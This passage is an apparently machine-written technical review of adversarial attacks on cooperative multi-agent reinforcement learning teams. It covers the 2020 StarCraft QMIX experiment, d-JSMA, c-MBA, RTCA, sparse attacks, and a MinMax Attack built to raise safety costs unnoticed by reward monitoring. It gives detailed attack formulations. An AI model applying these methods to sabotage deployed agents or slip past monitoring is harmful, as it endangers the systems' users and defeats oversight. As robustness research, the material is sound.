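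So the ratio stays the same, but the targeted attack on the Stalker is harder to carry out in practice. A change of 0.28 in the Stalker's health entry equals 22 of its 80 hit points, and many entries can't change that much without leaving their valid range. Short observations may therefore make targeted attacks harder mostly by requiring changes too large to be possible or believable.

### When the attacker can change only some inputs

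An attacker may not be able to alter every input. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted PGD to random subsets of an image's inputs and, in other tests, to random directions. They used classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the attacker can change $k$ of $d$ inputs, the success rate depends almost entirely on

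$$\epsilon \Big( \frac{k}{d} \Big)^{1/q} .$$

An attacker who can change only half of the inputs needs twice the L-infinity budget, or 1.4 times the L2 budget, for the same success. The formula follows from the linear argument, because the attacker's sum has fewer terms, and it worked well for everything except L1 budgets.

Success fell sharply only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the inputs. For an ImageNet picture, 10% is about 15,000 numbers, so the threshold does not carry over to an observation of 96 numbers. The inputs the attacker could change were also chosen at random, and an attacker who can choose the most useful ones should do better than the formula suggests.

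An attacker can use only some of the 96 entries in the Stalker's list. If 16 of them hold its last action and its identity tag, they come from the agent's own software, and somebody who tampers with its sensors can't reach them. Of the other 80, only 47 are continuous measurements: the distance, two coordinates, health and shield of nine other units, plus the Stalker's own health and shield. By the formula, an attacker limited to these 47 needs about twice the L-infinity budget. If only three other units are in sight, 17 such entries remain and the factor is 5.6, unless the attacker invents a unit by filling in blank entries. These factors assume that all entries are equally important, which is only roughly true for an image and less true here.

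### How features differ from pixels

All pixels measure the same thing on the same scale, so a single limit $\epsilon$ on the change per input makes sense. A feature vector also contains entries that must be 0 or 1. An attacker who is allowed to change such an entry can flip it, which could have more effect than many small changes. A single $\epsilon$ doesn't account for this.

Valid ranges also reduce the attacker's options. If a unit has full health, its health entry can only go down, which is useless to an attacker who needs it to go up. Some entries also depend on each other. An enemy three units to the west and four to the north must be five units away, and changing only one of these numbers creates a contradiction that a simple check would reveal. Lin and colleagues note that the attack of Carlini and Wagner would need a differentiable loss function with some of these constraints built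 in.

Lin and colleagues also found that changing one feature often moves the Q-values of all actions in the same direction, a problem that has more to do with what the features mean than with how many there are. In their example, the victim's own health had the largest effect, which makes sense because a healthier unit can expect more reward whatever it does. An equal shift in all Q-values doesn't change which action the victim chooses, so the attacker needs changes that affect the actions differently. This is why they perturb features in pairs.

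In the linear argument, if the weights for two actions have a correlation of 0.9, the attacker needs about 3.2 times the budget required with uncorrelated weights to change which action scores highest. Removing nine tenths of the inputs would have the same effect if the weights were uncorrelated. A long observation would not help the attacker much if all its features behaved like health. Image experiments can't measure this effect for agents, because a classifier's scores for different classes don't follow a common quantity like the expected return.

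Input features that are irrelevant to the task can still be useful to an attacker. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot that observes a human whose position has nothing to do with the robot's task. The trained policy kept substantial weights on those inputs, and an adversary could exploit them through the human's movements. The effect disappeared when the robot trained alongside humans who walked naturally, although the weights did not fall to zero.

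Developers can also make an observation coarser on purpose. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) proposes a defence that maps observations to a limited set of values, so that many small changes have no effect. But coarse observations aren't safe by themselves, as the grid-world agent of Zhang and colleagues shows.

### More agents and more time steps

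An attacker who can disturb all five agents in 2s3z can change 480 inputs. This is not equivalent to changing one observation of 480 numbers, because each agent chooses its action from its own observation. Changing the other four agents' inputs does not help make the Stalker walk north. Disturbing all five agents lets the attacker change more actions, and several modest mistakes may hurt the team even when the attacker cannot cause one large mistake.

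Disturbing earlier time steps helps the attacker more directly, because a recurrent agent remembers past observations. An attacker who disturbs ten observations in a row has up to 960 inputs that can influence a single choice. If all of them counted equally, the required change per input would fall by a factor of about 3.2 by the linear argument, but older observations probably have less influence. An attack that optimises each step separately does not deliberately use these extra inputs.

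### Tests on agents

Direct tests of observation size in reinforcement learning are rare. The closest is *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which studied contests between two simulated robots. The attacker controls one robot and can influence the other's observations only by moving. The attacker's joint positions make up 24 of the victim's inputs in a sumo contest between humanoid robots, and 15 in the same contest between four-legged robots. The attacker won far less often in the four-legged version.

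This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence, because the comparison has only two points and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple. The difference in body probably explains much of the gap, since the linear argument predicts a factor of only about $\sqrt{24/15} \approx 1.3$.

Another of their experiments keeps the body and the task the same. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observation with a fixed value. The normal runner lost 86% of games against the adversarial blocker, while the runner that could not see it won 99%. Against an ordinary blocker, hiding the position raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78%. Removing the inputs an attacker can influence can therefore protect an agent, but it makes the agent play worse in normal conditions. The experiment removed all of these inputs at once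 and did not limit the size of a perturbation, so it doesn't show how vulnerability grows with the number of inputs.

No published experiment appears to vary only the length of a cooperating agent's observation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' method of copying inputs would be easy to adapt to SMAC. One could train teams on observations in which every number appears four times, then let the attacker change each copy independently. The agents would have the same information as before, but by the linear argument, half the change per input should have the same effect.

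## The 2020 StarCraft experiment: one perturbed agent in a team of five

Lin and colleagues tried their attack on a trained QMIX team in the 2s3z battle. They tampered with the observations of one Stalker and left the other four agents alone. The team's reward fell from the maximum of 20 to 9.4, and the team no longer won any games.

The team hardly ever lost without an attack. The paper gives its win rate as 98.9% in the abstract and 99.80% in a table based on 500 games. The table's figure corresponds to 499 wins, but no whole number of wins out of 500 gives 98.9%, so the abstract's figure must come from other games or be an error.

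The paper dates from March 2020. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) followed two months later and deals with systems whose components may fail through hardware faults, software flaws or malicious attacks. The earlier paper's claim to be the first study of its kind is therefore safest if it refers only to tampering with a team member's observations.

### What the attacker can do

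The attacker can change the 96 numbers that the Stalker's network receives, but not the game or the other agents' observations. The researchers fixed the victim in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Zealot would have been a better target. A Zealot that stops blocking the enemy might expose both Stalkers, or its failure might matter less because two other Zealots remain.

To learn which actions are harmful, the attacker must fight many practice battles with the team and see the shared reward. To find the perturbation, the attacker needs the gradients of the victim's network, which means white-box access. In the standard set-up that Samvelyan and colleagues describe, all the agents share one network, and an identity tag in the input shows which agent it is controlling. Anyone who can read the Stalker's weights therefore has the whole team's weights. Changing the tag might also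 make the network control the Stalker as if it were a Zealot, but this would require access to the agent's software.

The experiment doesn't include a single-agent comparison, so it can show whether a two-step attack overcomes the obstacles in this battle, but not whether attacking a single agent would have been easier.

### Five ways to choose the target action

Lin and colleagues compared five rules for choosing the target action:

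- **Random:** the attacker picks any available action.
- **Lowest own Q-value:** the attacker picks the action that the Stalker's own network rates worst.
- **Lowest $Q_{tot}$:** the attacker runs each of the Stalker's actions through the mixing network and picks the one with the lowest joint action-value.
- **Trained adversary:** a DQN learns from practice battles which actions lower the team return.
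- **Regularised adversary:** the same DQN also pays a penalty for choosing actions that the Stalker strongly disfavours.

The adversary is trained on the negative of the team's reward, including the results of the Stalker repeatedly acting against its team, so errors in $Q_{tot}$ don't affect it.

However, the most harmful action is useless to an attacker who can't make the Stalker take it, which is the reason for the penalty. In simplified notation, the regularised adversary's loss is

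$$L(\phi) = \Big( -r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\phi(o', a') - Q_\phi(o, t) \Big)^2 + \lambda \Big( \max_{a} Q_v(o, a) - Q_v(o, t) \Big) .$$

The first term is the usual DQN error, where $Q_\phi$ is the adversary's estimate of how well an action serves the attacker, $t$ is the target action the adversary selects, and $o'$ is the next observation. In the second term, $Q_v$ is the victim's Q-values. The bracket contains the gap that the perturbation has to close before the Stalker prefers the target action, and $\lambda$ weights this gap. With $\lambda = 0$, the second term vanishes, leaving the ordinary trained adversary.

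For example, the Stalker's Q-values are 6.1 for attacking, 5.9 for stepping back and 3.0 for walking north. Walking north is therefore 3.1 below attacking, and stepping back is 0.2 below. Suppose the adversary expects walking north to lower the team return by 0.8 and stepping back to lower it by 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the penalties are 0.62 and 0.04. Subtracting them from the expected damage leaves 0.18 for walking north and 0.46 for stepping back, so the adversary chooses the milder mistake, stepping back. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, it chooses walking north.

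A $\lambda$ that works for one team may not work for another, because the penalty depends on the scale of the victim's Q-values, which is partly arbitrary in QMIX.

### What direct control does to the team

To test the choice of action separately, the researchers let the attacker control the Stalker directly. This shows how much damage each rule could do if the perturbation always worked. The table gives the average team reward for four of the rules and lists what the attacker needs to apply each one.

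| Rule | Needed to choose the action | Team reward | Reduction from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 11.10 | 8.90 |
| Lowest own Q-value | The victim's network | 10.52 | 9.48 |
| Lowest $Q_{tot}$ | The agents' networks, the mixing network and the full state | 10.58 | 9.42 |
| Trained adversary | Practice battles and the team reward | 9.39 | 10.61 |

Training an adversary clearly helped, but random actions alone achieved 84% of its reduction in team return. They also cut the team's win rate to 3.4% (17 of 500 games), which leaves little room for a cleverer rule to improve. If the attacker wants the team to lose, precise knowledge of the team return adds very little on this map.

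The rewards look less extreme than the win rates because the four unperturbed agents keep fighting. One point of reward corresponds to about 51 of the 1,020 unscaled points for damage, kills and victory. A reward of 9.39 equals about 479 points, almost exactly what the team earns for killing three of the five enemies if all three are Zealots. The difference between random actions and the trained adversary is 87 points, roughly half the value of one enemy Stalker. The attacker is unlikely to push the reward near zero unless the four unperturbed agents stop dealing damage.

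In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) later trained a Stalker to work against its QMIX team on the same map and obtained a similar reward of 10.07, with no wins.

It is unclear why random actions do so much harm. The two armies are equal, so losing one of five fighters puts the team at a serious disadvantage even if the other four play well. But those four also learned to fight beside a Stalker that did its part, and they may play badly when it does not. None of the five rules makes the Stalker stand still. An idle Stalker would be a useful baseline, because any further drop in reward would come from active sabotage and not just missing firepower.

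The two rules based on Q-values scored almost the same, 10.52 and 10.58, because QMIX's monotonic condition makes both choose the same action, apart from ties. The difference of 0.06, about three points of damage, is therefore mostly chance and gives a rough idea of how much the averages vary between batches of games.

This also limits what the comparison shows about estimating team reward. The poor result for $Q_{tot}$ fits the argument that it misjudges sustained mistakes. But the mixing network added no information about which of the Stalker's actions was worst, so the experiment tested the same ranking twice. A critic that takes every agent's action as input, without the monotonic restriction, could have ranked the Stalker's actions differently.

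The averages have no error bars, but the trained adversary outperformed the Q-value rules by more than 1.1 points of reward, which is probably too much to be due to chance. If the reward varied between games with a standard deviation of 2, an average over 500 games would have a standard error of only 0.09. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because an adversary trained from a different starting point might have learned a better or worse strategy.

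### Changing features in pairs

In the second step, the attacker has to make the Stalker choose the target action by changing its observation. Lin and colleagues first tried FGSM and its iterated version, it-FGSM. With FGSM, the team still won 28.7% of its games. This figure is a win rate, although the text calls it a reward.

FGSM changes distances, health values and unit types alike, so the researchers adapted a method that changes only a few entries, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They call their version d-JSMA.

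JSMA computes how each output of a network would respond to a small increase in each input. An input is useful if increasing it raises the target output and lowers the sum of the other outputs. JSMA changes the most useful input by a step $\theta$, recomputes the derivatives and repeats this until the target output is the largest or the attack reaches its limit on changes.

Few single features in SMAC pass this test, because many of them move all the Q-values in the same direction. For example, increasing the Stalker's health might raise the Q-value of walking north, the target action, at a rate of 2 and the sum of the other ten Q-values at a rate of 22. Health would fail because the other Q-values rise too. Increasing the distance to the nearest enemy might lower the target's Q-value at a rate of 0.5 and the sum of the others at a rate of 24. Distance would fail because the target's Q-value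 falls. Increasing both together would raise the target's Q-value at a rate of 1.5 and lower the sum of the others at a rate of 2, so the pair would pass.

For a pair of features $p$ and $q$, JSMA computes

$$\alpha_{pq} = \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial o_p} + \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial o_q} , \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{a \neq t} \Big( \frac{\partial Q_a}{\partial o_p} + \frac{\partial Q_a}{\partial o_q} \Big) ,$$

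here written with Q-values as the outputs. The pair qualifies if $\alpha_{pq}$ is positive and $\beta_{pq}$ is negative, and its score is $\alpha_{pq} \, |\beta_{pq}|$. In the example, the score is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. The attacker increases both features of the pair with the highest score. To find features worth decreasing, the attacker reverses the two sign conditions.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* already pairs pixels in 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, because very few single pixels met the condition, so pairing is not limited to short observations. That attack uses the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when one rises, the others must fall in total. The earlier outputs have no such constraint, and neither do Q-values. The need for pairs therefore seems to come at least partly from the type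 of output rather than the number of inputs.

A short observation also reduces the computation needed for the search. The Stalker's observation has 96 features, which give 4,560 pairs to score, compared with 306,936 for a digit image of 784 pixels and about 11 billion for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker could score all 142,880 groups of three features in the Stalker's observation, which is fewer than the number of pairs in the digit image.

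The score can favor a pair that leaves the target further behind the Stalker's preferred action, because it adds together the changes in all the other actions' Q-values. Suppose the Stalker prefers to attack the nearest Zealot, and a pair raises that action's Q-value at a rate of 3, raises the target's at a rate of 1, and lowers each of the other nine at a rate of 1. The sum of the others falls at a rate of 6, so the pair qualifies with a score of 6, even though the preferred action's lead over the target grows at a rate of 2. Comparing the target only with the action that currently has the highest Q-value would avoid this.

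### Why the step size grows

The attack on digits used a step of 1, which turned a pixel fully on, because smaller steps meant changing more pixels and the aim was to change as few as possible. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and changed 4% of the pixels on average. A step of 1 is much less suitable for SMAC, where it could turn a nearly dead Stalker into a healthy one.

However, a small fixed step can fail. Suppose changing a pair by 0.1 closes the gap between two Q-values by 0.3, and the attacker may change at most five pairs. Making the Stalker step back requires closing a gap of 0.2, so one pair is enough. Making it walk north requires closing a gap of 3.1, but five pairs close only 1.5. If the effect grows in proportion to the step, four pairs would be enough with a step of 0.3. But using that step every time would triple the change for stepping back, where 0.1 was enough.

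The "d" in d-JSMA stands for "dynamic" and refers to the step size. The attack starts with a small step and increases it if the agent does not yet rank the target action highest. This keeps perturbations small for easy targets and allows larger ones for difficult targets.

At the smallest fixed step, 0.1, the team won only 2% of its games when the attacker aimed at the actions with the lowest Q-value, but 83% when the attacker aimed at the trained adversary's targets. With 100 games per test, chance can't explain a difference this large. The trained adversary's choices had done the most damage under direct control, but they were almost harmless here because the attacker mostly failed to make the Stalker carry them out.

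This result is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the penalty, which is that a large gap in Q-values indicates a difficult target. The action with the lowest Q-value always has the largest gap, yet targeting it worked best at the smallest step.

The linear argument about input dimension suggests an explanation. If $y$ is the action the Stalker would normally take, the change per input needed to make it prefer $t$ is about

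$$\epsilon \approx \frac{Q_y - Q_t}{\| \nabla_o (Q_t - Q_y) \|_1} .$$

The required change per input is the gap between the two Q-values divided by a denominator that is large if they respond differently to the observation and small if they rise and fall together. A gap of 3.1 with a denominator of 31 requires a change of 0.1 per input, while a smaller gap of 1 with a denominator of 4 requires 0.25. The trained adversary may often have chosen actions whose Q-values move together with that of the Stalker's preferred action. If so, training it with a penalty on the whole ratio would lead it to choose targets that are easier to induce than those it would choose with a penalty on the gap alone.

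Another possibility is that the attack aimed at the lowest-rated action often failed to produce that action but still caused some other mistake. Random actions are enough to lose nearly every game, so a failed targeted attack could be almost as damaging as a successful one. Telling these two explanations apart would require knowing how often the Stalker took the intended action, which can't be determined from win rates.

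### The size of the perturbations

The most damaging perturbation attack, which used d-JSMA, reduced the team's reward by 10.62, compared with 10.61 when a trained adversary controlled the Stalker directly. On this map, low-dimensional observations did not prevent perturbations from doing about as much harm as direct control.

The observations had to change quite a lot, though. The perturbations had an average L1 norm of 8.33, or 0.087 for each of the 96 features. If no feature changes by more than 1, at least nine must change. In the attack on digits, the average change per pixel was at most 0.04, less than half as much. The difference is consistent with short observations being harder to attack with small changes, but digits and StarCraft units differ in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

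Targeting the actions with the lowest Q-value required the smallest perturbations, with an average L1 norm of 6.34, 24% less than in the most damaging attack. If the results under direct control carry over, even complete success with these targets would leave the team with a reward of about 10.5 instead of 9.4. For an attacker who only wants the team to lose, this is still the better choice, and it requires no practice battles.

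These norms are averages of the perturbations the attack used, not a limit set on it. They don't show the size of the largest single changes or whether the altered observations were still possible in the game. They also can't be compared directly with the L-infinity budgets in the single-agent tests.

### A battle the team could win blind

All of these results come from one easy map, 2s3z. Samvelyan and colleagues found that a simple script, which makes the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it is dead, wins 90% of games on this map. QMIX won 99%, while agents that each learned on their own won 75%.

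*SMACv2* reports training teams with MAPPO, whose critic sees only the state, while letting each agent observe only the time step and its own identity. On 2s3z, these teams did as well as teams with full observations. Because the battle always starts the same way, the agents can largely repeat a memorised series of actions.

A team that ignores its observations can't be misled by changes to them. The 2s3z battle can be won without those observations, so the QMIX team's weakness there must come from what its network had learned to rely on. The researchers did not train a QMIX team to play 2s3z without observations, but there is no obvious reason one couldn't succeed.

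The repetitive battles probably helped the attacker as well. In another test from *SMACv2*, the time step alone was enough to predict QMIX's joint action-value with an error below 10% on all but two of the maps examined. An adversary trained in battles this repetitive meets much the same situations in the real attack, so it may only have to memorise a harmful series of moves. If teams and starting positions were random, it would have to learn which mistake is harmful in each new situation, and estimating the team return could matter more than it did on 2s3z.

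The training algorithm also affects how well a team withstands an attack. When Guo and colleagues attacked with FGSM on this map, a QMIX team won 9.38% of its games, but a MAPPO team won 65.62%.

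## Experiments in which the attacker can read the victims' networks

Lin and colleagues fixed one Stalker as the victim and disturbed it at every step of an easy battle. Later studies with similar access to the victims changed these conditions one by one. They used robots with continuous actions, let the attacker pick new victims at every step, limited the attacker to a few steps, and accounted for the teammates' reactions.

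### A learned model in place of the game

c-MBA, the attack by Pham and colleagues, gets round the missing gradient of the environment with a learned model $f$, which predicts the next state from the current state and all agents' actions. The attacker doesn't estimate the team return at all, but chooses a failure state $s_{fail}$, in which the team does badly, and pushes the team towards it one step at a time:

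$$\min_{\eta} \; d\big( f(s, u^1, \dots, u^n), \, s_{fail} \big), \qquad u^i = \pi^i(o^i + \eta^i), \qquad \|\eta^i\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $\pi^i$ is the policy of agent $i$, and $\eta^i$ is zero for every agent that isn't a victim. The perturbed observations must also stay within their valid ranges. At each time step, the attacker solves this problem with PGD, following the gradient of the distance back through $f$ and the victims' policies to their observations.

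The victims were MADDPG teams. Each team controlled one simulated robot, with the joints divided among its agents. For example, Ant has four agents with one leg each, and HalfCheetah has two or six agents.

An attacker who understands the robot can specify the failure state by hand. For Walker2d it is a height of zero, because the episode ends when the robot falls, and for HalfCheetah it is a forward speed of zero. An attacker without such knowledge can use the state that followed the recorded transition with the lowest reward. On the robots, this worked at least as well as the hand-picked state.

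With an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and one victim on Ant, c-MBA lowered the team reward by 66% more than an adapted version of the 2020 two-step attack. Its reduction was about six times that from Gaussian noise and nine times that from uniform noise. The ratios were similar with two victims and half the budget. But in a task with three simple moving agents, c-MBA was only slightly better than noise when it attacked two agents, and clearly better only when it attacked all three.

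The model of the robot doesn't need to be accurate. On Ant, 100 rounds of training on a million samples reduced the model's mean squared error from 1.24 to 0.33. One round on 200,000 samples reduced it only to 0.79, but attacks based on that model did about as much damage as attacks based on the better-trained one. This is plausible because the attacker needs only the rough direction in which each action moves the state, and errors don't accumulate in a one-step prediction. The test covered only one agent of one robot.

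In their main comparison, Pham and colleagues used a million transitions for the model and a million steps for the adversarial policy, so the model needs less data only if a crude model is good enough. They also collected part of the model's data with a random policy, to keep it from fitting only the trained team's behaviour, but an outsider could hardly make a deployed team act at random.

The attacker can also choose new victims at every step. An exact formulation gives each agent an on/off switch, but choosing victims is NP-hard in general. Pham and colleagues replace the switches with a small network that divides the perturbation among the agents, and they update the network and the perturbation together by gradient steps. They then select the agents with the largest shares as victims. On HalfCheetah with six agents and a budget of 0.05, learned selection reduced the reward by 33% more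 than fixed victims, 80% more than random victims and 35% more than greedy selection.

At every step, the greedy method tries each possible set of victims and keeps the one whose predicted next state is closest to the failure state, which should be the best choice by the attack's own measure. Yet in most cases it did less damage than staying with the best fixed victim. The distance to a bad state after one step is evidently only a rough guide to how much return the team will lose, so switching victims on that basis can weaken the attack.

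### A new value estimate for the fixed team

Zhou and Liu worked on StarCraft battles, where actions are discrete, and tackled the estimate of the team return directly. Their attack, RTCA, trains a new value network $\tilde{Q}(s, \mathbf{u})$ by Sarsa while the team's policies stay fixed. Its target is

$$r + \gamma \, \tilde{Q}(s', \mathbf{u}') ,$$

where $\mathbf{u}'$ is the joint action that the team took in the next state. The network takes in the full state and every agent's action, and it has no monotonic restriction. The agents sometimes act at random while the attacker collects data, so the network also learns from mistakes.

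Sarsa does not assume perfect play, but it still assumes that the team keeps playing as it did in the recordings, when nobody was attacking it. For a well-trained team, such as the one in the lever task, the two assumptions give nearly the same values.

At every step, the attacker searches for the victims and actions that give the lowest $\tilde{Q}$ while the other agents keep to their normal actions. The search method is differential evolution. Each candidate is a list of victims with an action for each, and new candidates arise from three existing ones:

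$$D_{new} = D_1 + 0.5 \, (D_2 - D_3) .$$

The formula treats agent and action numbers as quantities. Agent 4 is numerically halfway between agents 3 and 5 but need not resemble either, so there is little reason to expect the differences to guide the search.

The number of candidates in the attacker's search also mattered little. On the map 3s5z, which has three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, a QMIX team with one victim won 39% of its games with 10 candidates, 32% with 400 and 29% with 1,000. These differences amount to only a few games.

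After choosing the victims and target actions, the attacker uses a single FGSM step, within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, to raise the probability of each target action and lower that of the original one. Zhou and Liu also ran the attack with the team's own joint action-value in place of $\tilde{Q}$. The table gives the percentage of games the team won in each case.

| Team and map | No attack | One victim, own value | One victim, Sarsa | Two victims, own value | Two victims, Sarsa |
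|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 8m | 97 | 74 | 84 | 35 | 29 |
| QMIX, 2s3z | 97 | 52 | 52 | 10 | 10 |
| QMIX, 3s5z | 90 | 48 | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| QMIX, 3s6z | 90 | 39 | 35 | 0 | 6 |
| VDN, 8m | 100 | 84 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| VDN, 2s3z | 90 | 87 | 52 | 39 | 6 |
| VDN, 3s5z | 84 | 42 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The new estimate barely improved the attack on QMIX teams. With one victim, these teams won an average of 53% of games over the four maps when the attacker used $Q_{tot}$, and 51% when it used Sarsa. Each figure comes from about 32 games, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. For VDN teams, Sarsa reduced the average win rate from 71% to 42%.

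This is a better test of $Q_{tot}$ than the 2020 experiment, in which the mixing network could not change the ranking of a single victim's actions. Here the attacker also used $Q_{tot}$ to choose which agent to disturb, and it worked about as well as a network trained for the purpose. These battles therefore provide little evidence that QMIX's $Q_{tot}$ misleads an attacker. But both estimates assume that the attack ends after the current step, so they may share an error.

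VDN's estimate worked poorly for the attacker even with just one victim, which is harder to explain. In a single state, even a plain sum can correctly value a mistake by one agent if the team usually takes the best joint action. The reason may be that VDN's sum depends only on what each agent has seen, while QMIX's mixing weights depend on the full state.

The assumption of an undisturbed future should matter more when there are many victims. Zhou and Liu compared RTCA with a team version of PA-AD, whose director learned while all agents were under attack. On 3s5z, the QMIX team lost every game with four or more victims. RTCA reduced the team's reward more than PA-AD with four victims (10.3 against 10.6), but PA-AD reduced it more with six (8.4 against 9.1) and eight (8.3 against 9.1). PA-AD may have done better with more victims because its director learned under continued attack. RTCA's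 search may also have been too limited, since eight victims with 14 actions each have about 1.5 billion joint actions, and differential evolution started with 400.

### A few agents at a few steps

How few wrong actions does it take to make a team fail? Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put a price on each one. Their attacker receives

$$-r_t - \lambda \, c_t$$

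at every step, where $c_t$ is the number of victims whose action differs from the one they would normally take. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer changes. The attacker replaces the victims' actions directly and leaves their observations alone, so the results show what a perfectly successful perturbation could do at those steps.

The attacker uses reinforcement learning to decide when to intervene and which action to impose. Hu and Zhang use two small games to show why simple rules based on Q-values can fail. In one, an agent makes a series of choices and receives a reward only at the end. At an early point, its three actions have Q-values of 50, 49 and 48. The usual rule would impose the action with the lowest Q-value, 48. But the action with a Q-value of 49 leads to a final choice between a reward of 49 and one of −100, while every other ending pays at least 0. An attacker who may change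 two actions should therefore impose that action and then force the choice that pays −100.

The second game tests when to attack. The path to −100 starts at a state where the agent's two actions differ by only 1 in Q-value, so a rule that attacks where the difference is largest misses it. In both games the Q-values are exactly right, but only if good play follows.

The StarCraft experiments used QMIX for both the teams and the attacker. Hu and Zhang trained each attacker five times, dropped the runs with the highest and lowest win rates, and tested the other three over 1,000 games each. The table gives the range over those three runs.

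| Map and victims | Games won without attack (%) | Games won under attack (%) | Changed actions per game | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, one of three Marines | 97.2 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 23 |
| 2s3z, agent 1 | 97.5 | 0.4–0.5 | 11–12 | 119–120 |
| 2s3z, agent 2 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 22–24 | 44–46 |
| 1c3s5z, the Colossus | 99.5 | 0.0–0.1 | 4.0–4.1 | 44–46 |
| 1c3s5z, one Zealot | 99.5 | 77–80 | 42–45 | 56–61 |
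| 25m, one of 25 Marines | 98.4 | 66–74 | 45–52 | 57–63 |
| 25m, five of 25 Marines | 98.4 | 16–19 | 3.5–4.1 each | 56–59 |

Some agents matter much more to the team than others. On 1c3s5z, about four wrong actions by the Colossus, a large and powerful unit, made the team lose virtually every game, but the team still won over three quarters of its games when a Zealot took more than 40 wrong actions. On 25m, one Marine could do limited harm even when it acted wrongly most of the time, but about 19 wrong actions spread over five Marines made the team lose more than 80% of games.

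On 2s3z, agents 1 and 2 are presumably a Stalker and a Zealot, as SMAC numbers the Stalkers first. An attacker could make the team lose through either of them, so the Stalker was not a uniquely good victim in the 2020 experiment. The two attacks seem to work differently, though. SMAC ends a 2s3z battle after 120 steps and counts it as a loss if any enemy units are still alive. With agent 1 as the victim, the average battle lasted almost 120 steps, so most must have run out of time.

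When an attacker changes only a few actions, it matters a lot when it changes them and which actions it substitutes. In the 2020 experiment, a Stalker that acted at random throughout the battle made the team lose nearly every game on 2s3z. When Hu and Zhang replaced an agent's action with a random one in 10% of steps on the same map, the team still won 97.1% of its games. The learned attack also changed about 10% of the actions, and the team won almost no games.

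Another attacker learned when to strike but always imposed the victim's lowest-rated action. On 3m and 8m, where all units on the team are Marines, it did about as well as the fully learned attacker. On 2s3z, the team still won 22% of games, even though this attacker changed almost three times as many actions as the fully learned one. Knowing how each mistake affects the team return is therefore valuable to an attacker who must avoid attention and can change only a few actions.

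### Several victims and teammates who compensate

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies attacks meant to raise a team's safety cost without lowering its reward, so that anyone who monitors only the reward won't notice them. In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, the team incurs this cost when, for instance, a robot comes too close to an obstacle, and training tries to keep the expected cost below a limit.

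The attack, called MinMax Attack, builds on two properties that only teams have. The first is non-separable coupling, which is the effect of changing several victims' actions together minus the sum of the effects of changing each one alone:

$$\Delta_{coupling} = \Delta_{joint} - \sum_{i} \Delta_i .$$

Suppose two cars approach a junction. If one brakes late, the other gives way and the expected cost rises by 1. If both brake late, it rises by 10. The coupling is then $10 - (1 + 1) = 8$, and an attacker who assesses the cars one at a time would badly underestimate the danger. Coupling can also be negative. In the game with payoffs 10, 0, 0 and 6, changing one action loses 10 but changing both loses only 4, so the coupling is $4 - (10 + 10) = -16$. Whether the coupling is positive or negative, an attacker who optimises the victims' actions jointly can do at least as well as one who combines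 separately chosen actions, because the joint search includes that combination.

The other property is cooperative resistance, a change in the unattacked agents' actions that reduces the safety cost. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a team is exactly at its safety limit, such a response can cancel the effect of a small harmful change by the victims, to a first approximation. The proof requires a smooth cost function and teammates whose actions influence the cost. It shows that a suitable response exists, but trained agents may not make it, since each acts only on its own observation and cannot react until the next step.

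MinMax Attack prepares for resistance when it selects the target actions:

$$\mathbf{u}_M^{\star} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_M} \; \min_{\nu} \; Q\big(s, \mathbf{u}_M, \mathbf{u}_U + \nu\big), \qquad \|\nu^j\|_2 \le \alpha \sigma^j .$$

$\mathbf{u}_M$ contains the victims' actions, $\mathbf{u}_U$ contains the other agents' normal actions, and $\nu$ contains the corrections those other agents could make. The limit on each correction depends on a constant $\alpha$ and on $\sigma^j$, the spread of agent $j$'s actions. In the main version, $Q$ is the critic for safety cost. If one set of target actions raises the cost to 10 but the other agents could reduce it to 3, and a second set raises it to 7 but they could reduce it only to 5, the attacker picks the second set.

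The attacker alternates between updating the corrections and updating the target actions, typically making ten correction updates for each target update, for five rounds. The attacker then uses PGD to search for observation perturbations that bring the victims' actions as close as possible to the targets.

A test at a simulated junction gives some support to the idea of resistance. The attack did the most damage with $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.06, so allowing for moderate corrections helped. Including the resistance term also made the predictions better match the direction in which the other agents changed their actions at the next step, especially when the safety cost was high.

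Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the damage. If the attacker disturbs $m$ agents at one step, the expected safety cost rises by at most

$$2 m^2 \epsilon L B, \qquad B = c_{ind} \Big( p_{unsafe} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \Big) .$$

$L$ limits how fast an agent's action probabilities change with its observation, and $B$ limits how much the critic's value can change when one agent changes its action. In $B$, $p_{unsafe}$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, and $c_{ind}$ scales one agent's influence. One factor of $m$ comes from summing the changes in the victims' action probabilities, and the other comes from summing their effects on the critic. Zhu and colleagues infer that attacking more agents may raise the cost more than enlarging the perturbations.

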